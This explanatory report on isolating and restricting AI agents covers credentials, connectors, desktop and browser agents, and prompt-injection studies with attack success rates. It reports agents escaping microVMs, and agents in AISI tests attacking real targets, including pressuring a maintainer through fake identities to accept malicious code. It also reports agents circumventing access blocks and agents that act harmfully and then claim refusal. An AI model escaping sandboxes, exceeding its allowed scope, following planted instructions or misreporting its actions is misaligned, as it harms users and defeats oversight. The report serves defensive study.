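OpenAI paused training on its most capable models until 1 October, and about three weeks later announced that it would train frontier models without internet access. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *OpenAI met sous cloche ses IA les plus avancées* describes the replacement as an "offline world", a large collection of stored web pages. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI addestra l'AI senza Internet dopo le evasioni degli agenti*, OpenAI made the change because models can find flaws and configuration errors in even the most secure test environments. In one experiment, OpenAI told a group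 of agents to break out of their microVMs, and they succeeded.

Taking agents offline limits them, because browsing the live web helps make them more capable. Techniques de l'Ingénieur reports that Anthropic considers complex web research hard to simulate faithfully. An agent working from a stored copy of the web can't look up today's prices or send an email, so outside training, this setup suits only jobs that need nothing beyond material collected in advance.

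### When the internet is open on purpose

In late July 2026, agents being tested by UK AISI took unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and it had switched off the model developers' cyber classifiers. The agents were supposed to attack only a cyber range, a simulated network built for such tests. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models, and agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs.

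| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Nine of 43 runs is about one in five, but this isn't a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and later agents reused accounts and files left by an earlier one. In some runs, a mistake in the task description led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the intended scope. Other agents crossed the limit even though they had the instructions they needed.

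In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It used several made-up identities to pressure the maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

The agents stayed inside their virtual machines and didn't try to break out. They crossed a limit that AISI had in mind, but no software enforced it and their instructions didn't spell it out. In its account of the tests, OpenAI agrees that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet. AISI says it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

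An explicit instruction might have prevented some of the actions, but an allow-list might not have stopped the worst one. The agent made its malicious proposal on GitHub, where many programmers publish tools, so a list meant for downloading tools would probably have included it. A proxy that allowed downloads from GitHub but refused attempts to create accounts or post changes would have been more likely to stop the agent. AISI is now adding finer network controls to its cyber ranges, as well as monitoring that can block actions during a test.

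In a third case, Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, ran hacking exercises that were supposed to be offline, but a configuration error left the environment connected to the internet. The fictional target in one exercise happened to have the same name as a real website, and the model attacked the real site, according to OpenAI's account (quoted in Willison, 2026).

| | OpenAI | AISI | Irregular |
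|---|---|---|---|
| Did the testers intend to allow internet access? | No, apart from packages | Yes | No |
| How did the agents get access? | Through flaws in the package service | The testers provided it | Through a configuration error |
| What would have addressed the cause? | No path from the agents to a service with internet access | Rules about what agents could do on each site | A check that the environment was really offline |

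A manager at the security company Forescout argues in TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* that in these incidents, the instructions described one boundary while the technology enforced another. That fits Irregular's exercise well, but at AISI there was no clear instruction. The operators mistakenly assumed that the agents would infer the limit.

### Keys that an agent can use but not read

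An agent can usually use a credential without its code having access to it. With credential injection, a proxy outside the agent's environment keeps the key and adds it to the agent's requests.

1. The agent's code sends a request without the real key.
2. The proxy checks that the request is going to the service for which it holds the key.
3. It adds the key and forwards the request.
4. The service replies, and the proxy passes the reply back to the agent's code.

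The second step stops hostile code from using the proxy to send the key to an attacker's server. The flaw that Docker fixed in November 2026 was dangerous because it could let keys reach unapproved destinations.

Anthropic's argument for this approach is that a credential can't leak from a sandbox it never enters, whether the danger is a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker. But the agent can still use the credential through the proxy. If a proxy had added PocketOS's token to every request to Railway, the agent could still have deleted the database without seeing the token.

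Operators therefore combine injection with more limited credentials. A per-session token, like Cowork's, works for only one session. A read-only scope restricts a credential so that the service rejects any request to change something.

| Credential | Can hostile code copy it for later? | What can hostile code do during the session? |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent key inside the environment | Yes | Anything the key allows |
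| Permanent key added by a proxy | No | Anything the key allows |
| Session token inside the environment | Yes, but only until it expires or someone revokes it | Anything the token allows |
| Read-only session token added by a proxy | No | Read what the token covers |

Anthropic writes that companies can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more broadly than one that can change live data. Read-only access rules out a disaster like the one at PocketOS, but it doesn't keep information private. An agent that can read a customer list and contact an outside server can send the list there. Read access can sometimes also let an agent make changes. For example, an agent that can read Alice's mail can read the password-reset links that websites send her, and with a browser it could use them.

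Separate tokens also make incidents easier to investigate and contain. Many of OpenAI's test environments shared an Artifactory credential, so staff couldn't use it to trace a request to one agent or to disable only that agent's access.

These measures control only the credentials that the operator issues, and an agent with internet access may find others. OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, all with write access. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub token that another developer's model had left where anyone could read it. The proxy that Anthropic added to Cowork protects against this on one service, because it refuses every credential except the session's own. An operator can write such a rule for each service on a short allow-list, but not for the whole internet.

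### Connectors

A connector gives an agent access to an outside service, such as a mailbox, a calendar or a company's document store. Requests to the connector usually don't pass through the environment where the agent's code runs. If Alice puts her agent in a container with no network and gives it a connector to her mailbox, the agent can still send mail. The model generates a request to send a message, and the harness passes it to the connector. The connector sends the message over its own network connection, using the login Alice granted it, so the container's rules don't apply.

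A connector adds actions to the interface (I) and has its own permissions (P) and boundary (B). The login's scopes and the connector's list of functions limit what the agent can do through the connector, so a stronger sandbox does not restrict those actions further.

A local connector is a program on the user's computer, while a remote one runs on a provider's servers.

| | Local connector | Remote connector |
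|---|---|---|
| What can it reach? | Files, databases and programs on the computer, if its account allows it, as well as outside services | The outside service and whatever data the agent sends it |
| Can the user inspect its code? | Usually | Usually not |
| Can it change after the user approves it? | Not if the user fixes the version | Yes, at any time |
| What could a malicious one damage? | The user's computer and connected accounts | The connected account and any data sent to it |

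Anthropic prefers local tools in one respect, because a company can read the code, pin the version and be sure that the tool won't change. A remote provider can change what its connector does after a company has approved it. Anthropic continuously reviews the connectors in its own directory and advises treating all others as untrusted. It suggests trying those first with invented data, in an environment where a malicious tool could do little harm.

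But being able to inspect a program doesn't limit what it can do. An uninspected local connector may run with all the user's rights, and Cowork runs local connectors outside its virtual machine. A remote connector with narrow scopes has no direct access to the computer, so it may well be the safer choice for someone who can't read code.

A connector that passes every security check can still load untrustworthy content, such as a GitHub README file that contains planted instructions. In Claude Code and Cowork, proxies can inspect what a tool returns before the model receives it. Anthropic says this adds delay and doesn't catch everything, but prefers it to checking the logs afterwards.

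Connectors can also create risks in combination that they don't create separately. An agent that can both read shared documents and send mail could follow an instruction planted in one document and mail the contents of another to a stranger. One remedy is to have a separate agent with no mail connector read the documents and return only structured facts, such as an invoice's number and amount. Anthropic warns that this can backfire if the main agent trusts those results more than it would trust the document, because it is then more likely to follow an instruction that gets through.

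## Agents that control a desktop

Many programs have no connector, and some have no programming interface. An agent can still operate them as a person would, by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. Fortune (2026) credits Anthropic with pioneering this kind of agent in a 2024 beta, but notes that such agents still weren't mainstream in September 2026.

According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Claude Cowork first looks for a connector, then tries a browser, and clicks through desktop programs only if neither works. Fetching messages through a Slack connector takes seconds, while finding them on the screen takes much longer and goes wrong more often.

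### How the agent sees and clicks

The harness sends the model a screenshot, an accessibility tree or both. An accessibility tree is a structured list of the windows, buttons and text fields on the screen. Operating systems provide it mainly for screen readers. The model replies with an action, such as clicking at certain coordinates or typing some text. The harness performs the action and sends back the new state of the screen.

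Suppose Alice asks an agent to enter a £480 invoice in an old accounting program.

1. The first screenshot shows a list of suppliers. The model requests a click on "New invoice".
2. The next screenshot shows an empty form. The model requests a click in the amount field and then types 480.
3. The new screenshot shows 480 in the reference field, because the click landed slightly too high. The model clears it and tries again.
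4. The amount is now in the right place, so the model requests a click on "Save".
5. The last screenshot shows a message that the program has saved the invoice, and the model tells Alice that it has finished.

An accessibility tree can give a button's exact position. With only a screenshot, the model has to estimate the position, which is harder when the button is small or the program uses an unusual colour scheme.

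The screen can also change between the screenshot and the click. If a dialog box opens just before step 4, the click meant for "Save" may land on a button in the box. Chen and colleagues warn that a short delay is enough to cause such an error. The agent can correct a wrong number in a form, as in step 3, but it may not see the result of a bad click until the program has acted on it.

### Every program the session can open

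An office agent with a file reader and a web tool can't send mail, even if the employee's account has permission to. If the same agent controls the employee's desktop, it can open the mail program, which is probably signed in already, and click "Send". As with a shell, the interface (I) allows so many actions that the permissions (P) and the boundary (B) have to provide nearly all the limits.

The wide interface also makes desktop control useful. Anthropic suggests it for internal dashboards and specialised tools that have no connector. But the agent can also reach programs that nobody considered when setting it up, such as the system settings or a window connected to a company server.

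The agent also reads more than its task requires. Each screenshot can include whatever is visible on the screen or in the approved programs, such as a colleague's salary in an open spreadsheet. Anthropic advises users to close sensitive files first, and strongly advises against using the feature with financial accounts, legal documents, medical records or programs that contain other people's personal information. Many internal dashboards contain such personal information, so the advice rules out much of the work people would want a screen-using agent to do.

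### Reading invoices without paying them

Suppose Alice wants the agent to read invoices but never pay them. A connector makes this simple if the accounting service treats reading and paying as separate operations, because the connector can offer only reading. On a desktop, the agent does both by clicking. Chen and colleagues call a click "weakly semantic", meaning that the action itself indicates little about its effect. A click at the same coordinates might open an invoice on one screen and pay it on the next.

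Alice could try to enforce her rule in several places.

| Where the rule applies | What it can distinguish | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Individual clicks | Positions on the screen | The same position has different effects on different screens |
| Programs | The accounting program from other programs | Approving the program allows both reading and paying |
| Names in the accessibility tree | A button called "Pay" from one called "Open" | The name may be missing or vague, and a keyboard shortcut may do the same thing |
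| A second model that looks at the screen | What a click would probably do | The model can misjudge the screen |
| User roles in the accounting program | Reading from paying | The program may not have a read-only role |

The last option is the most reliable because the accounting program can identify each operation before performing it and refuse it, however the request arrives. The agent needs a separate read-only login and must not be able to switch to Alice's. If the program doesn't offer read-only logins, as older ones may not, Alice has to rely on a model's judgement or keep the agent out of the program.

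### Where to put the desktop

An operator can let an agent control the user's live desktop, a separate session on the same machine, or a remote or virtual desktop.

| | Live desktop | Separate session | Remote or virtual desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which logins can the agent use? | Any that the user has left open | Those copied or added to the session | Those added to the desktop |
| Which files can it open? | Nearly all the user's files | Depends on the session's account and shared folders | Files someone has copied or shared |
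| What could it damage locally? | The user's own programs and settings | The session and anything shared with it | The remote or virtual desktop |
| What is the main drawback? | The agent has the user's authority | Someone has to set up and maintain the session | Someone has to move the data and programs the task needs |

Huang and colleagues argue that none of the usual choices gives an agent both the user's real working environment and a proper way to recover from mistakes. A cloud desktop leaves the user's computer intact but lacks the half-finished spreadsheet and open browser tabs that the task may need. A second physical computer has the same problem and costs more.

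Separate sessions isolate the agent to different degrees. The Windows agent workspace gives the agent its own account. TClone, built by Huang and colleagues, copies the user's running workspace into a container for the agent. The agent can't damage the original windows and files, but the copy includes browser cookies, so the agent may still be logged in to the user's accounts.

The same caution applies to remote desktops. OpenAI's dots, always-on agents launched in September 2026, each have their own cloud computer and browser. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that they also use connected tools and follow up by email, text message and Slack. A dot's mistakes on its own computer do little harm to the user's laptop, but a message it sends to the wrong customer is as hard to take back as one sent from that laptop.

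### Cowork's clicks outside its virtual machine

Anthropic's Claude Cowork runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, but the agent's clicks happen outside it. Anthropic states that computer use has "no sandbox between Claude and your applications". The clicks happen on the user's computer even when the Cowork session runs in the cloud.

Suppose Alice connects her invoices folder to Cowork and keeps her tax return somewhere else. The agent's shell commands and file tools can't open the tax return because they are limited to the folder she connected. But if she also approves a word processor, the agent may be able to open the tax return from that program's File menu. Her approval applies to the whole program, which runs under her account and can read any file she can.

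On recent versions of macOS, Cowork runs in background windows without using the user's pointer or keyboard, and it generally waits if the user is typing. This keeps the agent and the user from interrupting each other, but it doesn't reduce the agent's access. The agent is still using the programs on the user's own desktop, even though it may feel like a separate session.

### How often attacks succeed

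*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in more than 50 simulated environments, including Windows, macOS, Gmail and PayPal. Its benchmark has 6,682 tasks, of which 3,876 are attacks. An automated attacker refined each attack against a stand-in agent, and people reviewed the results. A program decided whether an attack had worked by checking the state of the environment, for example whether money had moved.

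In the indirect attacks, an honest user asked for something legitimate and an outsider planted the harmful instruction. These attacks succeeded most often against agents built with Google's development kit, at 55.7%. In the direct attacks, the user was the attacker, and the success rate was highest against OpenClaw running the DeepSeek-V4-Pro model, at 59.6%. Even against Claude Code, the most resistant agent, just over 25% of attacks succeeded.

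These rates cover 14 fields of work, from finance to customer service, so they don't isolate the risk of controlling a desktop. The study also used attacks optimised to succeed, and its models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which their developers have since replaced. But it did find severe failures on desktops. In one Windows test, text hidden in an image led the agent to send saved Wi-Fi passwords to the attacker. Agents built with OpenAI's or Google's kit also often carried out a harmful action and then refused the request, so a user who read only the final message might think nothing had happened.

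Developers' own tests show a sharp improvement during 2026. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 on graphical interfaces, and *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's tests, covers the later Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives figures for Claude Opus 5 from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, and OpenAI reports Gray Swan's figures for OpenAI models.

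| Model | Type of test | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | Off | 17.8% at one attempt, 78.6% by 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | On | 57.1% by 200 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Computer use | Not specified | About 0.4% at one attempt |
| Claude Opus 5 | General prompt injection | Not specified | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
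| GPT-5.6 Sol | Coding, tools and computer use | Not specified | 27.0% within 15 attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra | Coding, tools and computer use | On | 8.5% within 15 attempts |

About a fifth of the attacks against Opus 4.6 still hadn't worked after 200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, practically all of them would have worked by then, so the model seems to have resisted some attacks consistently while remaining weak against others. Safeguards lowered the share of attacks that worked within 200 attempts, but it was still more than half.

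The low figure for Mythos Preview suggests that training can remove most of this weakness, at least against a single attempt. The Gray Swan figures are harder to apply to desktops because they combine several kinds of work. They also don't show that Opus 5 is safer than Astra, since the two developers may have used different sets of attacks (OpenAI's had 1,810).

OpenAI also sent 16,600 malicious emails to dots in simulated mailboxes, and none caused an unauthorised action. Human testers found ways to exploit dots, but these typically needed a lot of preparation and either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques. The email test provides little evidence about attacks that appear elsewhere on a screen, such as in a document or chat window.

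### Permission for each application

Cowork needs the user's permission before it uses each application. Users can also block applications, and Anthropic blocks investment and cryptocurrency platforms by default. An office worker can probably judge a request to use the calendar better than a request to run a shell command, and requests to use applications come up less often.

How much this approval protects the user depends on the application. Approving a calculator gives the agent very little access. Approving a file manager or a terminal lets the agent reach most of what the user's account can, and approving a browser may let it use dozens of services where the user is logged in.

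An action in one application can also affect another. In Anthropic's example, a link in an approved mail program opens in Chrome, which the user hasn't approved. Cowork can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening. This is usually harmless, but some links trigger an action as soon as they open, such as confirming a subscription.

An agent may also look for a way around a block. In one set of tests, OpenAI put models in work environments just after they had hit a restriction, such as an access-denied error. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the restriction in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%. The stakes were mostly low, and OpenAI had switched off outside controls that might have stopped the attempts. Still, an agent blocked from a bank's desktop program may try the bank's website, so it is safer to block both.

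### Confirmation before paying or sending

An agent can ask the user to confirm consequential steps, such as a payment or a message to a customer. OpenAI gives its deployed agents a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to stop and ask. It tested the policy on computer and browser tasks in realistic workplace programs. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and many similar-looking items, but each could be completed safely.

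| Unintended outcome | Sol without the policy | Sol with it | Astra without the policy | Astra with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent to the wrong place | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

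These figures describe what the agent did wrong in deliberately difficult tasks, so they don't measure how often attacks succeed or how often Astra fails in ordinary use. The policy helped Sol most with transactions. It hardly changed Astra's overall rate and didn't reduce Astra's data leaks. One possible reason is that a payment has an obvious point to stop, while an agent can leak data by attaching the wrong file to a message it was supposed to send.

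The model has to recognise when the policy applies, and Astra still made some unauthorised transactions with the policy in place. A firmer check is for the bank to ask the account holder to approve each payment on a phone that the agent can't operate. The request also needs to show the recipient and the amount, because a person who sees only "Allow Claude to click Continue?" can't tell what they are approving.

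### Pausing and taking over

Cowork users can stop the agent at any point. On a live desktop, Alice can also do a delicate step herself, such as submitting a tax form, and leave the rest to the agent. But she is unlikely to catch a mistake in time if the agent is working in a window behind hers or if she has left the room. Anthropic presents leaving the room as a normal way to use the feature.

The most reliable way to stop an agent is for the harness to stop performing its clicks. If the user instead tells a running agent that it may no longer do something, the agent has to understand and comply. OpenAI tested dots in 49 tasks where the permissions or scope changed partway through. They behaved correctly in 45, including all 17 with an explicit change of permission.

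Agents that keep working on the same desktop have more trouble with unstated changes. In another test, dots carried out a series of related tasks with different limits, which they had to infer from business records and other context. OpenAI found moderate violations, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. None of the violations was severe, but the result is a reason to start a fresh session for an unrelated job.

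### Snapshots and rollback

A snapshot records the state of a desktop so that the user can return to it later. It has to capture more than the files, because a desktop also has unsaved text, open windows, browser tabs and programs halfway through a job. TClone's snapshots cover all of these.

1. Before a task starts, TClone records a version of the user's workspace.
2. It makes a copy for the agent and leaves the original for the user.
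3. The agent works in the copy, and can make further copies to try several approaches at once.
4. If an approach fails, TClone discards that copy or returns it to an earlier version.
5. If one succeeds, TClone moves the whole copy or selected changes into the user's workspace. It can require approval before it transfers anything sensitive.

Speed matters because an agent may need a snapshot before every risky action. The copies share the same memory until one changes it, so TClone doesn't duplicate everything at the start. Huang and colleagues report that it copies a workspace up to 4.9 times faster than KVM, Linux's virtual machine system, and up to 3.4 times faster than CRIU, a tool that saves and restores running programs. In their test of the full agent loop, tasks took about half as long as with KVM. TClone is a research system that depends on a modified Linux kernel, so people with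 ordinary Windows or Mac computers can't simply install it. On a remote or virtual desktop, operators can already use ordinary virtual machine snapshots, which are slower.

Rollback restores only what the snapshot contains, such as a document the agent deleted or a setting it changed. It can't recall an email, reverse a bank transfer, withdraw a form submitted to a government website or make a disclosed password secret again. If the agent deleted files in a cloud service, only the service can restore them.

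Rolling back a desktop can lead the agent to repeat an action it has already taken on an outside system. Suppose the agent pays an invoice through a bank and then corrupts the accounting program. Alice restores the desktop to its state before the payment, and the program lists the invoice as unpaid again. Unless the agent checks with the bank or has a record stored outside the snapshot, it may pay twice. Running parallel copies of the desktop carries a similar risk, because the agent in each copy may send the same message or submit the same form.

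An operator can reduce these risks by holding messages and payments until the user accepts the agent's work. This suits a task that ends with a single email, but not booking a trip, where the agent can't choose a hotel until the airline has confirmed the flight. The user has to approve the flight before the agent can finish, and restoring a snapshot won't reverse that purchase.

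## Agents that control a browser

An agent that controls only a browser can't open an accounting program or rearrange the files on a desktop. For many people this limit makes little difference, because they use websites for their mail, banking and documents, and stay logged in. What the agent can do depends mainly on which browser it uses and what that browser stores about the user.

The agent loop is much the same as on a desktop, but the agent can also read the Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's structured record of the text, links and form fields on a page. An agent that also takes screenshots can read words inside pictures, which it might miss if it read only the DOM, but those words may include instructions from an attacker.

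### Three kinds of browser agent

Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Web*, sort browser agents by where the browser runs and what it inherits from the user.

| | Extension in the user's browser | Clean local browser | Remote isolated browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does it run? | In the browser the user already has open | In a new browser on the user's computer | On another machine |
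| Which cookies and accounts can it use? | Those of all the user's current logins | None at first, then any it logs in to during the task | None at first, then any the user logs in to there |
| Which tabs can it use? | The user's open tabs | Its own | Its own |
| Can it open the user's local files? | If the user permits it | Yes, by default | No |
| Which agents did the researchers test? | Do Browser | Browser Use | OpenOperator and OpenAI's Operator |

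A clean browser has no cookies or saved passwords from the user's main browser, but it may still have access to the user's files. Browser Use, for example, starts without any logins but runs on the user's computer and can normally open documents there. A remote browser starts without the user's logins or files. Some remote browsers, including Operator, can keep the logins a user enters, so they may have access to many of the user's accounts after a few weeks of use.

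The scheme has no separate category for browsers with a built-in agent, such as Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. Comet is closest to an extension. It runs on the user's computer, and its agent, the Assistant, can use accounts the user is logged in to. According to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, the Assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Anything visible on the page may therefore leave the user's computer.

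Comet users have sued Perplexity, alleging that the browser sends the company the full address of every page they visit, even when they aren't using the Assistant or have turned off access to their browsing history (Engadget, *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*). A web address can contain search terms or an account number. The browser itself allegedly sends this data, so restricting the agent would not stop it.

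The maker of a browser can build in firmer limits on an agent than the maker of an extension can. A built-in agent may therefore have the same logins as an extension but be more tightly restricted.

### How an agent gets around the same-origin policy

A browser may have pages from dozens of sites open at once, and each page can run its owner's code. The same-origin policy prevents one site's code from reading another site's data. Two pages have the same origin only if their protocol, domain and port (a number that identifies a service on a machine) all match.

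Suppose Alice has her bank open in one tab and a recipe site in another. The same-origin policy stops the recipe site's code from reading her balance, but Alice could still read it and type it into a comment on the recipe site, because the policy restricts only the code of websites.

An agent in Alice's browser can move between sites as freely as she can, which leads to the following argument.

1. The agent can open any site that Alice can, and act there with her login.
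2. It reads text that strangers have written, such as comments on the recipe site.
3. It sometimes follows instructions in that text.
4. A stranger's comment can therefore lead the agent to read Alice's balance at the bank and send it to the stranger.

The same-origin policy still prevents the recipe site's code from reading the bank's page, but the stranger doesn't need any code. Filters that remove malicious code from comments don't help either, because the stranger's comment is in plain English.

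Better training can weaken only the third premise. Alice might also fall for a trick, such as a phishing email, but she wouldn't normally mistake a comment under a recipe for an instruction from her employer. An agent may make that mistake.

*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on Operator that began when a user asked it to investigate a problem report on GitHub, where anyone can post one. The report contained planted instructions. Operator followed them, taking the user's private email address from Hacker News, where the user was logged in, and sending it to a site the attacker controlled.

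A rule that blocks only one way of reaching a page is weak because a browser offers many others. When Meng and colleagues stopped Browser Use from going directly to Hacker News, the agent found the site through a search engine and clicked the result.

### What a logged-out browser still risks

If the agent uses a browser with no logins, the first premise is mostly false. The agent can still visit the bank's website, but it sees only the public pages. Shapira and colleagues describe nine kinds of attack and what each one needs, so we can work out how many would still work without logins.

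| What planted text can lead the agent to do | What the attack needs | Is it possible without logins? |
|---|---|---|
| Read private messages or bank statements | A login | No |
| Post, buy or send mail as the user | A login | No |
| Reveal a saved password or reset an account | A login, or a browser that fills in passwords | Only if the browser still fills them in |
| Join a call with the camera on | Permission the user once gave a site | Only if the browser keeps that permission |
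| Send out local files | Access to the files | Yes, if the agent has that access |
| Stop early, or repeat a step endlessly (two kinds) | Nothing | Yes |
| Visit a site that the attacker chose | Nothing | Yes |
| Give the user false information | Nothing | Yes |

Logging out protects the user's accounts, but the agent can still carry instructions from one site to another. It may also carry private details that the user typed into the task, such as a home address or travel dates. A logged-out browser on an office laptop may still be able to open internal pages that don't require a password.

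False information can harm a user even when the agent isn't logged in to any account. If Alice asks a logged-out agent to find the cheapest flight, it can't spend her money. But if a planted comment leads it to recommend an expensive flight, she may buy the ticket herself. Shapira and colleagues suggest asking the agent several versions of the same question and comparing the answers, because a planted instruction may work for only one wording. They didn't test this, and it would presumably miss a false price that appeared in every answer.

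### What the attacks achieved

To test the attacks, Shapira and colleagues built a travel website called City-Explorer, where visitors could post comments. They wrote comments that looked like helpful guidance for the agent's task, then asked agents to do ordinary jobs such as summarising the page.

| Agent | What it did |
|---|---|
| Do Browser | Joined a video call with the camera and microphone on, sent a saved Facebook password to the attacker's server, and posted a confession of theft on Twitter |
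| Browser Use | Sent a system file from the user's computer to the attacker's server |
| OpenOperator | Reloaded a page until the agent crashed |
| Operator | Posted an embarrassing comment as the user, left for a BBC page, and summarised New York City instead of the page it was given |

The researchers used test accounts, so the tests exposed no real passwords. The most damaging results came from the agent with access to the user's own browser. The remote agent with no logins wasted time and crashed, but it had no account to misuse.

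They also measured how reliably some of the attacks worked on Browser Use, running each one 20 times with GPT-4o and 20 times with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Attacks that interrupted the task or redirected the agent succeeded 90–100% of the time, and those that stole files or posted on social media succeeded 80–100% of the time. The researchers sometimes reworded an attack to suit a model, so the rates measure how reliably a prepared attack works rather than how likely an arbitrary malicious comment is to succeed.

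Meng and colleagues found much lower attack success rates when they reran WASP, a set of prompt injection tests for browser agents. Fewer than 17% of its attacks succeeded against OpenAI's o1, and fewer than 7% against GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Claude Sonnet. GPT-4o appears in both studies, so the choice of model can't fully explain the gap. WASP's attacks don't adapt to the agent, and Meng and colleagues consider them too weak to test a defence properly.

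Developers have since replaced all these models, and Gray Swan's tests suggest that the newer ones resist injection far better. But those tests weren't limited to browsing, and an attacker who uses a popular web page gets many more than the 15 attempts the tests allowed.

The risk also seems to depend on the kind of website. In the DTap tests, Chen and colleagues found agents easier to attack through messaging services such as Gmail and WhatsApp than through payment, shopping or travel sites. In one case, an attacker forged an email thread in which the user appeared to have approved sharing confidential data, and the agent sent the data out. A mailbox is full of real requests, so a false one is harder to spot there than in a product listing. People also receive password resets for their other accounts by email, so email is a poor place to start using a browser agent.

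### Checking web requests instead of clicks

Rules about clicks are as hard to write for a browser as for a desktop. Meng and colleagues instead check the HTTP requests, or messages, that the browser sends to the website after a click. These requests usually have a clearer meaning than the click itself. On GitLab, for example, adding a login key to an account produces one particular kind of request, whichever button or shortcut the agent uses.

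Their system, CELLMATE, is an extension for Chrome that works with any browser agent.

1. A website publishes an agent sitemap, which lists its requests and gives each one a meaning. In a partial sitemap for Amazon, one request means "view the cart" and another means "place an order".
2. The website or another trusted party writes policies that allow an action, forbid it or set a condition on it.
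3. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's task and chooses the websites and policies that the task needs. It doesn't read any web pages, so planted text can't affect its choice.
4. The user reviews the chosen policies and can change them.
5. While the agent works, the extension checks each request against the policies and blocks requests to unrelated websites.

The extension would have stopped the attack on Operator at two points. The task mentioned only GitHub, so the extension would have blocked requests to both Hacker News and the attacker's site.

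A policy can also limit how much an agent spends. If Alice asks for a coffee maker for at most $50, the extension must compare the order's total with her limit. On Amazon, the total appears on the page but not in the request that places the order, so the extension copies it from the page and keeps it until the agent checks out. If the agent changes the quantity and orders immediately, the copied total may be out of date, so CELLMATE slows the agent down until the page has updated. It can also count orders, because otherwise an agent with a $50 limit could place two orders of $49.

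#### How well it worked

In a test of 209 tasks on shopping, travel and programming sites, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each chose the right policies for at least 94% of the tasks in every category. They did less well when they also had to fill in values such as a spending limit, getting between 26 and 31 of 32 shopping tasks right. In one error, the user wanted to add a sofa to a wishlist, but the model chose a policy for adding it to the shopping cart.

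A mistaken policy can give the agent too few rights to finish the task. If it gives too many, the user has to notice the extra permission in the confirmation window. The window appears once per task instead of before every action, which should help, but people who approve dangerous shell commands may also approve an overly broad policy.

To test the blocking, Meng and colleagues wrote scripts that behaved like an agent completely under an attacker's control. The user's tasks were to comment on a GitLab issue and to upvote one. The scripts tried 12 attacks, such as deleting a project or stealing an access token, and CELLMATE blocked them all. Every attack required actions that the chosen policies didn't allow, so the test shows that the extension enforces its policies but not that those policies would cover every attack.

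The extension increased the time for a series of 11 page visits from 13.93 seconds to 14.94 seconds with a sitemap of 100 entries (7.25%) and to 16.02 seconds with 300 entries (15%). It used only about 25 MB of memory. An agent usually spends much longer waiting for its model, so most users probably wouldn't notice the delay.

#### What it can't check

CELLMATE can't stop an agent from misusing an action that the task needs. If the agent is allowed to comment on GitLab issues, it can post an insult or a secret in a comment. The extension also doesn't track where data came from. If Alice asks the agent to read a shopping list in Gmail and order the items on Amazon, the policies have to allow both sites, and planted text in an email could still change what the agent orders.

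Some websites send updates through WebSockets, which are lasting connections whose messages often use a site's private format. CELLMATE doesn't check these messages. It also relies on the agent being unable to change browser settings or open local files, and on no other extension interfering with requests.

The largest obstacle is writing and maintaining the sitemaps. Meng and colleagues wrote one by hand for 51 GitLab functions, and somebody would have to write one for every other website and update it when the site changed. Actions missing from a sitemap would get no better protection than they have now. The researchers expect website owners to write the sitemaps because owners want to protect their users. GitLab might, but the researchers' main example is Amazon, which has gone to court to keep a browser agent off its site. Volunteers could write the sitemaps instead, as they write the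 filter rules for ad blockers.

### Comparing the safeguards

Google's design for agents in Chrome also sets limits by website. Meng and colleagues explain that its Agent Origin Sets determine which origins the agent may only read and which it may also change, and that Google combines them with model-based safeguards. This is much easier to set up than CELLMATE because it doesn't need a list of every action on a site, but it is less precise. To post one comment on GitLab, an agent would need write access to the site, which could also let it delete a project.

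Limits on which pages an agent can open matter even if it can't change anything on them. A browser requests a page by sending the page's address, which can contain data. An agent that can open any page could therefore send a secret to an attacker's site by putting it in the address.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Logged-out browser | Use of the user's accounts | False information, and leaks of anything in the task |
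| List of allowed sites | Contact with all other sites | Any action on the allowed sites |
| Read or write access for each site | Changes on sites the agent may only read | Any change on sites it may write to |
| CELLMATE's policies | Actions the task doesn't need | Misuse of the actions it does need |
| Confirmation before sensitive steps | Steps that the model recognises as sensitive and the user refuses | Steps that the model treats as part of the task |

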